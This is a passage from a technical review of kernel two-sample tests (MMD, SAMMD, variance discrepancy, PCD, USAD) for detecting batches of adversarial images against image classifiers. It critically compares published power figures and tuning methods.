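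The calculation also applies to attacks if the categories are those the network assigns. An attack that pushes every image towards the same wrong label creates the same imbalance as the deer. An attack that spreads its wrong labels evenly leaves the proportions unchanged, so the test can detect only differences within the predicted categories.

A tester can remove the effect of the mix of categories by comparing images only with clean images of the same category. Grosse and colleagues tried this on raw inputs, grouping images by either their true category or the network's predicted label. In their MNIST results table, grouping by true category reduced the batch size needed to detect the saliency-map attack from 100 images to 50, and made the decision-tree attack detectable with 50. Grouping by predicted label didn't improve detection of either attack. But in the text, they describe these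 results the other way round. This discrepancy matters because a defender has only the predicted labels.

Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, moved the per-category comparison to values computed inside the network. They reasoned that images wrongly assigned to a category should have different internal values from images that belong there. For each category, they set aside up to 100 clean images as a reference. They then measured the MMD from that reference to small groups of either other clean images or adversarial examples that the network had placed in the category. They compared the network's output probabilities, which come one step after the penultimate layer, and left earlier features to future work.

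The method's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial group gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, averaged over categories and budgets, increasing the group size from one image to 20 raised the AUC from 71.5% to 87.4% for FGSM, from 87.4% to 91.2% for PGD, and from 92.6% to 95.8% for CW. On MNIST, almost every AUC was above 98%.

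These figures do not give the detection power at a 5% false-alarm rate, because an AUC averages over all thresholds. The perturbation budgets were also large, up to 0.3 (about 77/255). More seriously, Saha and colleagues discarded the clean test images that the network misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 71.8% accurate, so this removed more than a quarter of the clean images. In deployment, those images would stay in the batch under the wrong predicted class, where they could look much like adversarial examples.

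Splitting the batch also has statistical drawbacks. Fifty images spread over ten categories leave about five in each. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would also raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of clean batches, unless the tester lowers the level of each test.

A single test can avoid the second problem by summing the per-category statistics and shuffling images only among those with the same predicted label. The exchangeability argument then applies within each label, whatever the mix of categories. The argument is only approximate if the classifier makes many mistakes, because a change in the true mix also changes which images are misclassified under each label.

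### When the attack targets another network

So far, the features have come from the classifier under attack. A firm vetting outside data may not know which network an attacker used. The firm's test then depends on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another.

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 on clean CIFAR-10 images, attacked one using PGD with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and took the features from the other. They varied the batch size from 10 to 100 images and, in a separate experiment, the proportion of adversarial images. They report that SAMMD still worked well, and attribute this to transfer between the two networks.

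Zhou and colleagues obtained much worse results for the same test. They always took features from a ResNet-18 and attacked that network, one of two wide ResNets (WRN-28 and WRN-70), or a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture. The budget was 4/255, and each batch held 50 adversarial examples. The table gives the power of SAMMD.

| Attacked network | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | FGSM | PGD |
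|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.434 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
| WRN-28 | 0.387 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.769 | 0.319 |
| WRN-70 | 0.398 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.792 | 0.199 |
| Swin | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.403 |

The smaller differences in this table may not be reliable. SAMMD's power against PGD was 0.562 here but 0.83 in the experiment described earlier, which used the same network, budget and batch size. Results evidently vary between experiments by more than the quoted error margins of about 0.02. The fall from 0.995 to 0.387 for AutoAttack is far too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

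The most obvious difference between the two studies is the budget. An attacker can change each pixel value twice as much at 8/255 as at 4/255, which gives the changes a better chance of affecting a network they weren't designed for. Similarity between the networks may also matter, since ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 differ mainly in depth, but it explains little within Zhou and colleagues' results. AutoAttack images made on the Swin Transformer were about as hard to detect as those made on the wide ResNets, which are much more similar to ResNet-18.

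FGSM is the only attack in the table for which the test's power rose when the target was a wide ResNet. This is probably because a single step fits the attacked network less closely than many small steps do, so more of its effect carries over to other networks.

Part of the fall from 0.995 comes from the attacked network itself. SAMMD's power against AutoAttack was 0.748 even when WRN-28 supplied the features for images made on WRN-28. Switching to ResNet-18's features lowered it by about another 0.36.

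Neither study reports how many of the transferred images fooled the network that supplied the features. If most did not, their features need not have crossed any decision boundary, and we would expect the test to have low power. However, Zhou and colleagues say they test examples that fool "the threat model", and they use that term for ResNet-18 when describing the transfer experiment. Taken literally, this means every image in the table fooled ResNet-18, so failed transfer cannot explain the result.

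ResNet-18's features still contained a strong signal. VD, another of their statistics, compares how widely the features are spread, and it had a power of at least 0.993 against every transferred attack using features from the same network. SAMMD's loss of power therefore comes more from how it compares the features than from which features it uses. MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, kept a power of 0.937 against the AutoAttack images made on WRN-28, so a better choice of kernel may recover much of that power.

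## Choosing and tuning the kernel

Once the tester has chosen the features, the kernel determines which differences between the two groups raise the statistic. The simplest choice is a Gaussian kernel, which leaves only the bandwidth σ to set.

### The median heuristic

The usual starting point is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of images in the pooled sample. In the earlier example with three numbers in each sample, the 15 distances run from 0.2 to 1.4 and their median is 0.8. Because σ scales with the features, multiplying every feature by ten would leave the similarities unchanged.

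The table shows how the Gaussian similarity changes as σ moves away from the median distance, for three pairs of images.

| Bandwidth | Pair at half the median distance | Pair at the median distance | Pair at 1.5 times the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × median | 0.018 | 0.0000001 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5 × median | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 1 × median | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2 × median | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
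| 4 × median | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With a narrow bandwidth, only the few closest pairs contribute to the averages, so the statistic is noisy. If σ is so small that every similarity rounds to zero, the statistic is zero for every split of the pool. The p-value formula counts ties, so p is then 1 and the test cannot raise an alarm.

With a very wide bandwidth, all the similarities approach 1. When d is much smaller than σ, exp(−d²/σ²) is close to 1 − d²/σ², and substituting this into the formula for MMD gives

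MMD² ≈ (2/σ²) ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖².

The test now compares only the average feature vectors, so it would have almost no power against an attack that spread the features out without moving their average. The factor 2/σ² does no harm, because it shrinks the observed and shuffled statistics equally.

The median distance can be too large a scale for the kernel. A classifier's features cluster by category, and with ten equally common categories, about 90% of pairs come from two different ones. The median is therefore a typical distance between categories, while an attack may mainly change how images are arranged within them. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, studied this kind of problem with an artificial dataset called Blobs, where most of the variation is unrelated to the difference between P and Q, which occurs at a smaller scale.

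The heuristic ignores which group each image came from, so it doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. Shuffling images between the groups leaves the pool unchanged, so every split uses the same kernel. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) describes this argument as the first formal justification for a rule already in wide use.

Zhou and colleagues compute the median from clean features, which is also valid if those images are separate from the ones under test. A median taken from the reference sample alone depends on which images are in that sample, so the exact guarantee no longer applies, although the median is a single number and is unlikely to change the false-alarm rate much.

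### SAMMD's kernel

SAMMD replaces the plain Gaussian with a deep kernel, meaning one that passes its inputs through a neural network before comparing them. For two images x and y, Gao and colleagues define

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y).

The first component, s(x, y) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² / σ_φ²), is a Gaussian kernel on the penultimate-layer features φ. The constant ε₀ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. The last factor, q(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ_q²), is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves.

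The factor q makes the kernel characteristic for images, which a kernel on features alone is not. Multiplying out the brackets shows why, because it splits the squared MMD into two parts:

MMD²_k = (1 − ε₀) MMD²_sq + ε₀ MMD²_q.

Neither part can be negative. The second uses a Gaussian kernel on images. This kernel is characteristic, so the second part is positive whenever P and Q differ, and so is the total. Without q, the constant ε₀ would have no effect, because it would add the same amount to every similarity and cancel when the cross-group average is subtracted.

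This guarantee applies to unlimited data and has little bearing on a batch of 50 images. An attack barely changes pixel distances, so the second part is tiny for real adversarial examples. Biggs and colleagues note that ignoring unimportant features makes a kernel non-characteristic but can give it more power on a finite sample than a characteristic kernel has.

The pixel factor q can also make k too small to reflect similarity between features if σ_q is too low. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are nearly 20 apart in pixel space. With σ_q = 5, q is about one ten-millionth for such a pair, so k is almost zero however similar their features are. With σ_q = 80, q is 0.94 and k depends mainly on the features. Anyone implementing SAMMD should check typical values of q before running the test.

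The design comes from *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), whose test, MMD-D, trains the network inside the kernel to tell the two samples apart. SAMMD instead uses the classifier with its weights frozen, so only ε₀, σ_φ and σ_q need tuning, which takes far less data than training a whole network.

### The tuning criterion

The aim of tuning is to maximise power, and a large-sample approximation shows what to maximise. Suppose both samples contain n images and the distributions differ. The estimate of the squared MMD is then approximately normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation σ₁/√n, where σ₁ depends on the kernel and the two distributions. The test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, which settles to a constant as n grows. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

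power ≈ Φ( √n MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n σ₁) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term grows with √n and the second shrinks, so for large n the best kernel is the one that maximises

J = MMD²/σ₁.

Maximising the MMD alone would not work, because doubling every similarity doubles both the MMD² and its chance variation. The statistic gets larger without improving the test. Such rescaling does not change J.

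Since P and Q are unknown, the tester estimates J from samples. For each pair of positions i and j, let

H_ij = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

The average of H_ij over i ≠ j is the estimate of MMD² for two samples of equal size. The estimate of σ₁² is four times the variance of the n row averages of H. Gao and colleagues add λ = 10⁻⁸ to this estimate to keep the ratio from becoming very large when the variance is close to zero. They also leave out a constant that allows for dependence among adversarial images, arguing that it has an upper bound.

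The criterion J is less reliable for small batches because it ignores the second term in the power formula. For example, if MMD² = 0.02, σ₁ = 0.2 and r = 0.75, the two terms are 0.71 and 0.53 at n = 50, and the power is about 57%. At n = 200, they are 1.41 and 0.27, and the power is about 87%. The second term varies from kernel to kernel, so when it is large relative to the first, the kernel with the highest J may not have the highest power.

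Training a kernel to maximise estimated test power still appears worthwhile. In the experiments in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, kernels trained this way did better than kernels trained with an ordinary classification loss to separate the samples.

### The algorithm

A SAMMD test has five steps.

1. Divide the reference set and the query batch each into a training part and a testing part.
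2. Choose starting values for ε₀, σ_φ and σ_q.
3. Draw a random subset from each training part and compute the estimate of J.
4. Adjust the three parameters slightly in the direction that raises J, then return to step 3 with new subsets, for a set number of rounds.
5. Freeze the kernel, compute the statistic on the testing parts, and compare it with a threshold obtained by resampling those parts.

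Gao and colleagues trained the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, then kept it fixed while testing 100 random subsets of the remaining images. They repeated this process 20 times. On one graphics card, training once and running 100 tests took 12.5 seconds for SAMMD, 47.3 seconds for MMD-D and 1.2 seconds for an untuned Gaussian kernel.

The published algorithm computes the p-value without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, so anyone who combines it with a permutation test should add 1 to both.

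### Why tuning needs separate images

*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing the kernel on the same data as the test leads to rejecting the null hypothesis "far too often". If a tester tried five bandwidths on each clean batch and reported the lowest p-value, it would fall below 0.05 in 23% of batches if the five results were independent. Results from neighbouring bandwidths are correlated, so the true rate would be lower, but a trainable network offers far more than five choices. With enough freedom, tuning can find a function that separates any two groups of clean images. The permutation test does not correct for this, because the kernel is not retuned for each shuffled grouping.

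Repeating the tuning for every shuffle would restore the guarantee, but Biggs and colleagues warn that training a deep kernel hundreds of times could take a lot of computation. They also warn that each shuffle would produce a statistic on its own scale, which could raise the threshold so high that the test lost much of its power.

Splitting the data also restores the guarantee, because the testing images play no part in choosing the kernel, but it leaves fewer images for the test. Clean reference images are usually plentiful, so this matters mainly for the query batch. If half of a batch of 50 goes to training, 25 images remain, and the smallest difference in MMD that the test can detect rises by up to about 40%. Zhou and colleagues measured SAMMD's power against PGD at 4/255 as 0.83 with 50 query images, 0.65 with 30 and 0.49 with 20. To be worthwhile, tuning on half of the batch would have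 to more than make up for a loss of roughly this size.

Twenty-five images are also very few to tune on. If one image in five is adversarial, the training half contains only about five adversarial examples. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* notes that with too little training data, the estimate of J is poor and the kernel overfits to chance patterns in the training images that don't recur in the testing images.

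Gao and colleagues' power figures don't account for the images used in training, because their 500 adversarial training images were separate from the images they tested. Under the set-up they describe, detecting an attack in a batch of 50 requires 550 images from the suspect source. That is easy for a firm vetting thousands of purchased pictures but impossible for a monitor that tests each batch of 50 as it arrives.

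The operator could instead tune the kernel in advance on adversarial examples they generate, then use every incoming image for testing. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the kernel doesn't depend on the batch being tested, but the tuning helps only to the extent that the real attack resembles the one used to generate the examples.

Kübler and colleagues developed a method that uses the full sample both to learn the kernel and to run the test. It is inspired by selective inference, which corrects a test when the data it runs on also helped to choose it. They report that the test is correctly calibrated, but according to Biggs and colleagues it has low power in practice.

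### Combining several kernels

A tester can fix a list of candidate bandwidths and use them all instead of searching for one good one. The list can depend on the pooled images, for example as multiples of the median distance between them, as long as it doesn't depend on which sample each image came from.

**MMDAgg**, the method from *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), runs one test per kernel on the whole sample and raises an alarm if any test rejects. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at α, each test usually has to use a stricter level. With five kernels and α = 0.05, each test could use a level of 0.0102 if the tests were independent, or the full 0.05 if the kernels were identical. Real kernels fall in between, so MMDAgg finds the correction from the data. It uses one set of shuffles to set each kernel's thresholds and a second set to estimate how often at least one kernel would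 exceed its threshold by chance. It then searches for the most lenient levels that keep this rate within α.

The correction takes extra computation. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) runs MMDAgg with two sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 rounds of search, and MMD-FUSE with one set of 1,999 permutations.

**MMD-FUSE** merges the kernels into one statistic before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) writes out its simpler version for r equally weighted kernels:

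FUSE = (1/λ) log[ (1/r) Σ_k exp(λ MMD²_k) ].

The formula is a soft maximum, and its λ is a different constant from the one in SAMMD's criterion. As λ increases from zero, the result rises from near the average of the r values towards the highest. If three kernels give 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 and λ is 50, the result is 0.079, compared with an average of 0.05. Biggs and colleagues show that the result is never above the maximum and never more than log(r)/λ below it.

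Taking the plain maximum would also give a valid test if the tester recomputed the maximum for every shuffle, but it uses information from only one kernel at a time. If the set of kernels is rich enough, some kernel will separate the groups in every shuffle, so the observed statistic no longer stands out. Kernels with different bandwidths also produce MMD values of different sizes, so one kernel could dominate just because its values are larger. The normalised version of MMD-FUSE corrects for this by dividing each value by a scale for its kernel. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), which adapts the same construction to a related statistic, bases that scale on the average squared similarity.

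**MMD-DUAL**, from a 2025 paper called *DUAL* by a group that overlaps with Zhou and colleagues, also takes account of how much the kernels' results duplicate one another. If T is the list of MMD estimates and Σ is their covariance matrix on clean data, the combined statistic has the form

TᵀΣ⁻¹T.

If two kernels give estimates that both equal 2 and have unit variance, the combined statistic is 8 when the estimates are uncorrelated. It falls to 4.2 when their correlation is 0.9, because the second estimate adds little new evidence. Estimates of 2 and 0 would give 4 in the uncorrelated case but 21 in the correlated one, since such strongly correlated estimates rarely differ by that much on clean data.

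*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) had already combined kernels in this way, and its test had more power than MMDAgg in a range of simulations. A possible weakness of the quadratic form is that it discards signs, so unusually negative MMD estimates also raise the statistic even though they are not evidence of an attack.

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE don't require splitting the data. MMD-DUAL's combination formula doesn't either, since the covariance can be estimated from clean images alone. But the full method also learns its kernels, and any learning that uses the group labels must be done on images held out from the test.

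Combining kernels appears to help most with small batches. Zhou and colleagues tested batches of ten PGD examples at 4/255 and found a power of 0.29 for SAMMD, 0.34 for MMDAgg, 0.52 for MMD-FUSE and 0.75 for MMD-DUAL. They limited each test that combines kernels to two, to match the two statistics in USAD, so using more kernels might increase power.

The ranking of MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE in these experiments is doubtful. For batches of 50 images, all adversarial, one table in the paper lists a power of 0.912 for MMDAgg and 1.000 for MMD-FUSE. Another lists 1.000 for MMDAgg and 0.908 for MMD-FUSE, with the same attack, budget, network and batch size. It looks as if the two rows were swapped in one of the tables. MMD-DUAL's lead over SAMMD doesn't depend on which table is right.

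### How much the bandwidth matters

Gao and colleagues considered tuning essential. They compared three kernels on CIFAR-10 pixels, using FGSM and Square attacks with perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. The tuned Gaussian and the trained deep kernel both had much more power than the fixed Gaussian used in the 2017 studies.

Zhou and colleagues found that the bandwidth hardly mattered when they set it to different multiples of the median distance. They attacked a ResNet-18 using PGD with a budget of 2/255 and used 100 reference images and 50 query images.

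| Bandwidth | Power of SAMMD |
|---|---|
| 0.25 × median | 0.318 |
| 0.5 × median | 0.290 |
| 1 × median | 0.280 |
| 2 × median | 0.280 |
| 4 × median | 0.280 |

The power varied by only 0.038 across a 16-fold range. Part of that difference may be chance, because a power of 0.28 estimated from 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of about 0.014.

These findings are compatible, mainly because the second experiment did not include a very bad bandwidth. All five values lie within a factor of four of the median distance between features. A fixed bandwidth on pixels can be much further from the median distance. With σ = 1, two CIFAR-10 photographs 20 apart would have a similarity of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and any sensible tuning would improve on that. Most of what Gao and colleagues gained from tuning may therefore be available from the median heuristic without tuning.

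Gao and colleagues also used larger batches, mostly of 500 images. The power formula multiplies J by √n, so if tuning raises J from 0.05 to 0.10, the first term rises by 0.35 with 50 images but by 1.1 with 500. The same improvement in the kernel is therefore much easier to see with the larger batches.

Another possible explanation is that SAMMD's own tuning evened out some of the differences between the starting bandwidths. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether this tuning ran after they had set the bandwidth.

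The three identical values in the table also fit the behaviour of wide kernels. Once σ is so large that the test compares little more than average feature vectors, widening it further changes nothing. The narrowest bandwidth gave the highest power, as expected if part of the signal lies within categories. Narrower values might do better still, so a combination of kernels should include some bandwidths well below the median.

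Low sensitivity to the bandwidth is useful only if the test has adequate power, and here SAMMD missed about 70% of the attacked batches at every setting. VD, which compares the spread of the same features, had a power of about 0.78 at all five bandwidths.

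## Testing for changes in spread and local stability

VD reached a power of 0.78 with the same features, attack and batch size that gave SAMMD about 0.28, so the gap must come from how the two tests compare the features. Zhou and colleagues argue that the gap arises because attacks mostly cause changes that MMD is only weakly sensitive to in small batches.

### The argument against MMD

Zhou and colleagues describe MMD as most sensitive to shifts in the centre of the features, but they expect attacks to have two other effects. First, an attack pushes images out of the regions of feature space where clean images lie, which can make the features of a batch more or less spread out. They call this global uncertainty. Second, attacks tend to leave images close to a decision boundary and exploit patterns that small changes easily disrupt, so random noise should move the features of an adversarial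 example more than those of a clean one. They call this local uncertainty.

As a check, the group calculated the MMD and the variance of the features for many batches. Adversarial batches had clearly higher variance than clean ones, but the MMD values of the two kinds overlapped heavily.

"Centred" refers to the mean in the kernel's function space, not to the average feature vector. With a Gaussian kernel, that mean determines the whole distribution, so MMD can detect changes in spread, and the argument is only about power in small samples.

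Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, demonstrate this more cleanly with simulated data. They drew 50 points from each of two normal distributions in 50 dimensions and repeated the test 1,000 times. MMD had a power of 0.912 when the means differed. When only the variance differed, by 10%, its power was 0.071, hardly above the 5% significance level.

MMD is small here because it adds two differences that nearly cancel. Points from the wider distribution are, on average, farther from one another than from points in the narrower one. Similarity within the narrow group is therefore higher than similarity between the groups, while similarity within the wide group is lower than it by nearly as much.

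### Variance discrepancy

VD leaves out the cross-group similarities and compares the two groups' internal similarities directly. For a kernel k on penultimate-layer features, the variance of P is

V_P = E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P. A Gaussian kernel gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself, so V_P is 1 minus the average similarity of two random images. It is 0 if all images have identical features and approaches 1 as they move apart. The discrepancy is

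VD(P, Q) = (V_P − V_Q)².

Because of the square, a batch that is too tightly clustered raises the statistic just as one that is too widely spread does. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate for the reference set is

V̂(X) = 1 − [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the estimate for the query batch has the same form. The tester squares the difference between them and sets the threshold by permutation, as for MMD.

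The kernel exp(−d²) and the group X = {0, 0.2, 0.4} from the earlier example show the contrast with MMD. Let Y = {−0.6, 0.2, 1.0}, which has the same mean as X but is four times as wide. The average similarity is 0.925 within X, 0.377 within Y and 0.679 between the groups. Therefore

MMD²ᵤ = 0.925 + 0.377 − 2 × 0.679 ≈ −0.06,

VD = (0.075 − 0.623)² ≈ 0.30.

| Second group | Unbiased squared MMD | VD |
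|---|---|---|
| {−0.6, 0.2, 1.0}, same mean but wider | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| {1.0, 1.2, 1.4}, same width but shifted | 1.08 | 0 |

Six points are too few for a real test, and the permutation p-values for the wider group are 0.80 for MMD and 0.40 for VD. With enough data, MMD would detect the difference too. If P and Q were uniform over these two sets of points, the true squared MMD would be about 0.18, and the estimate would converge to that value as the samples grew. VD would never detect the pure shift, because its true value in that case is zero.

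### How VD relates to MMD

For a Gaussian kernel, E[k(x, x′)] is the squared length of the mean embedding, so V_P = 1 − ‖μ_P‖² and

VD(P, Q) = (‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_Q‖²)².

MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings, and VD compares their lengths. Vectors of different lengths can't be equal, so any difference that VD can detect also makes the MMD positive. With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, a change in V always shifts the mean embedding, although they write that the spread of the features can change without shifting it.

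VD's advantage must therefore come from less noise relative to its signal. The MMD estimate includes chance differences in every direction of the function space, while VD is affected mainly by those that change the embedding's length. VD therefore does better when the attack's effect lies along the embedding and worse otherwise.

The idea predates its use against adversarial examples. Song and Chen split their statistic into two parts, one equivalent to MMD and one that compares the similarities within each group. Their formulas imply that a two-sided permutation test on the second part gives the same result as VD when the samples are equal in size and the kernel is Gaussian.

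V is the total variance in the function space, summed over all directions. The maximum variance discrepancy (MVD) also compares how that variance is distributed among the directions, but this requires estimating a whole covariance structure, which is harder to do from a small sample than estimating a single number. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images in each sample, Zhou and colleagues measured a power of 0.957 for VD and 0.522 for MVD against FGSM, 0.597 and 0.455 against PGD, and 0.453 and 0.432 against CW.

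Mixing clean and adversarial images has a less obvious effect on VD. For an adversarial share η and a distribution A of adversarial examples,

V_Q = (1 − η)V_P + ηV_A + η(1 − η) MMD²(P, A).

The last term arises because a mixture of two separated groups is wider than either group alone. If A is the shifted distribution from the table, with the same spread as P, VD is zero for a wholly adversarial batch but about 0.08 when half the images are clean. If adversarial features cluster more tightly than clean ones, their narrower spread can offset the widening caused by the mixture, and VD is zero at one particular share of adversarial images.

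### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

PCD measures how the features of each image react to noise. The computation has four steps.

1. Make K copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy. Zhou and colleagues use K = 200 and a standard deviation of 1/255.
2. Pass the copies through the classifier and compute the covariance matrix of their features. Its diagonal shows how much each feature varies under noise, and its other entries show which features vary together.
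3. Repeat this for every image in the reference set and the query batch, so that each image is represented by one matrix.
4. Score each pair of matrices with a kernel ρ, and put the scores into the unbiased MMD formula in place of the feature similarities.

The result is

PCD = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} ρ(Σ_{xᵢ}, Σ_{xⱼ}) + [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} ρ(Σ_{yᵢ}, Σ_{yⱼ}) − [2 / (nm)] Σ_{i,j} ρ(Σ_{xᵢ}, Σ_{yⱼ}).

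If each image had only one feature, its matrix would be a single variance. Reference images with variances of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and query images with variances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 would then give a PCD of 1.08 with the kernel exp(−d²). This would be true even if the two groups had identical features before the noise.

For ρ, the group uses a Gaussian kernel on either the matrices or their logarithms. With logarithms, doubling the variance counts the same whether the variance started small or large. The group also reduces the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most.

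PCD is itself an MMD, applied to covariance matrices instead of features, so its success is evidence against applying MMD to the features alone, not against MMD as a measure of distance.

A linear approximation shows what the matrices contain. For small noise δ with standard deviation σ, the features change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The covariance is then approximately

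Σ_x ≈ σ² J Jᵀ.

PCD thus compares how steeply the features respond around each image. The formula omits the final layer, which sets the decision boundary, so an image close to the boundary has an unusual matrix only if the earlier layers also respond more steeply there.

Making fewer noisy copies speeds up PCD but can reduce its power. The group measured the results below with 100 reference images, 10 query images and PGD at 4/255.

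| Noisy copies per image | Power of PCD | False-alarm rate | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.348 | 0.061 | 0.239 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.374 |
| 200 | 0.498 | 0.054 | 0.643 |

A hundred copies are enough in this setting. Fifty copies probably leave too much sampling error in each matrix, which would hide part of the difference between the groups.

### Combining the two in USAD

USAD places the two statistics in a vector T = (VD, PCD) and computes

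USAD = TᵀΣ⁻¹T,

the same quadratic form that MMD-DUAL uses for several kernels. Let v and p be VD and PCD, each divided by its standard deviation on clean batches, and let r be their correlation on clean batches. The formula then becomes

USAD = (v² − 2rvp + p²) / (1 − r²).

Dividing by the standard deviations puts the two statistics on a common scale, and the middle term discounts evidence that they share.

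To estimate Σ, the tester repeatedly draws two separate groups of n and m clean images, computes VD and PCD for each pair of groups, and takes the covariance of the results. Σ then stays fixed for the observed split and all the shuffled ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays within α if the tester estimates Σ independently of the samples under test, which in practice means using other clean images. The combination's weights depend only on clean data and do not change with the attack, although they call it adaptive.

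To see whether the correlation matters, the group compared USAD with an equal-weight sum of the two standardised statistics, using PGD with 100 reference and 50 query images.

| Statistic | Power at 1/255 | Power at 2/255 | Power at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 0.797 | 0.779 | 1.000 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.752 | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| VD alone | 0.769 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| PCD alone | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.313 |

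USAD did better than the equal-weight sum at the two smaller budgets, by 0.045 and 0.024. Its lead over VD alone was only 0.028 and 0.002.

In a second ablation with the same attack and sample sizes, the group added MMD as a third statistic. Power fell from 0.769 to 0.611 at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. At larger budgets it was 1.000 with or without MMD. The standard error was at most 0.016, so the drops are too large to be sampling noise. A statistic with little signal still adds random variation to the total, which raises the rejection threshold.

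USAD's power at 1/255 was 0.797 in one of these experiments and 0.769 in the other. This difference is as large as USAD's lead over VD, so PCD may have contributed nothing in this setting. Including PCD can even reduce power. When only one in five images was adversarial, in batches of 50 attacked at 4/255, VD alone flagged 78% of batches and USAD flagged 35%. Attacks designed to suppress VD provide a stronger reason to include PCD.

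Leaving MMD out also means the test may miss a pure shift in the features, since neither VD nor PCD need respond to one. Song and Chen kept the MMD part. In their 50-dimensional simulations with 50 points in each group, their combined test had a power of 0.567 against a shift in the mean, compared with 0.651 for MMD alone. Against a change in variance, its power was 0.472, compared with 0.065 for MMD alone. A tester who doesn't know how an attack will change the features might accept the lower power against mean shifts to get the higher power against variance changes.

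### Do VD and PCD measure what they are meant to?

Zhou and colleagues first separated the two effects in a synthetic experiment. They used a two-dimensional classifier with a straight decision boundary, 50 points in each group and 200 repetitions. In one series they widened the query distribution at a fixed distance from the boundary, and in the other they moved the query points towards the boundary without changing their spread.

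| What changed in the query group | VD | PCD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.0000 |
| Spread 0.10 | 0.0617 | 0.0000 |
| Spread 0.40 | 0.2178 | 0.0000 |
| Distance from boundary 0.50 | 0.0030 | 0.0000 |
| Distance from boundary 0.10 | 0.0030 | 0.1206 |
| Distance from boundary 0.02 | 0.0027 | 1.6369 |

The almost perfect separation confirms that the two statistics can respond to different things, but it is weaker evidence about real networks. If the features were a linear function of the input, noise would produce the same covariance everywhere, and PCD would stay at zero however close the points came to the boundary. The features in this experiment must therefore respond more steeply near the boundary, but the experiment doesn't show whether a ResNet's penultimate layer does the same.

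The group then examined real attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 and 50 images in each sample. They measured the change in spread, |V̂(Y) − V̂(X)|, and the distance from each adversarial example's features to the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | Spread change | Power of VD | Power of PCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.046 | 0.261 | 0.222 |
| CW | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.234 |
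| PGD | 0.080 | 0.653 | 0.251 |
| FGSM | 0.140 | 0.794 | 0.311 |

VD's power rises with the spread change. This is almost true by construction, because the spread change is the square root of the VD statistic, and a larger statistic will usually exceed its threshold more often, whatever made it larger.

The boundary distances are more informative because PCD does not use them. FGSM's examples were the closest to a boundary and the easiest for PCD to detect. AutoAttack's were 2.11 away on average, and PCD detected them least often. However, the group reports no boundary distance for clean images, so the analysis cannot show that adversarial examples lie unusually close to the boundary. Four attacks are also very few for inferring a trend.

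### Were the images borderline before the attack?

Zhou and colleagues tested only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. This is reasonable because failed attacks do no harm, but it may select an unusual set of images. An attack with a budget of 1/255 can move an image's features only a limited distance, so it should succeed mostly on images that were already near a decision boundary.

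Such images could differ from a random clean sample even before the attack. Their features may lie between the clusters of two categories, which would affect VD, and may change more under noise, which would affect PCD. So part of the power measured at small budgets may come from which images the attack succeeded on rather than from how it changed them. This is an inference, since the group doesn't report how many images each attack succeeded on or how the originals of the successful examples behave in the test.

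Some of the results fit it. At 1/255, FGSM, the crudest attack, was the easiest to detect, and AutoAttack, the strongest, was among the hardest. FGSM takes one step and should succeed only on the most vulnerable images, whereas AutoAttack can succeed on many others, so its successes would be more like a random sample.

BIM and PGD are more closely matched. Both took five steps of one-fifth of the budget, but PGD started from a random point, so many of its pixel values could not reach the limit. This version of PGD should therefore be the weaker attack, and the images on which it succeeded should be a more selective set. At a budget of 1/255, VD flagged 65% of PGD batches and 21% of BIM batches.

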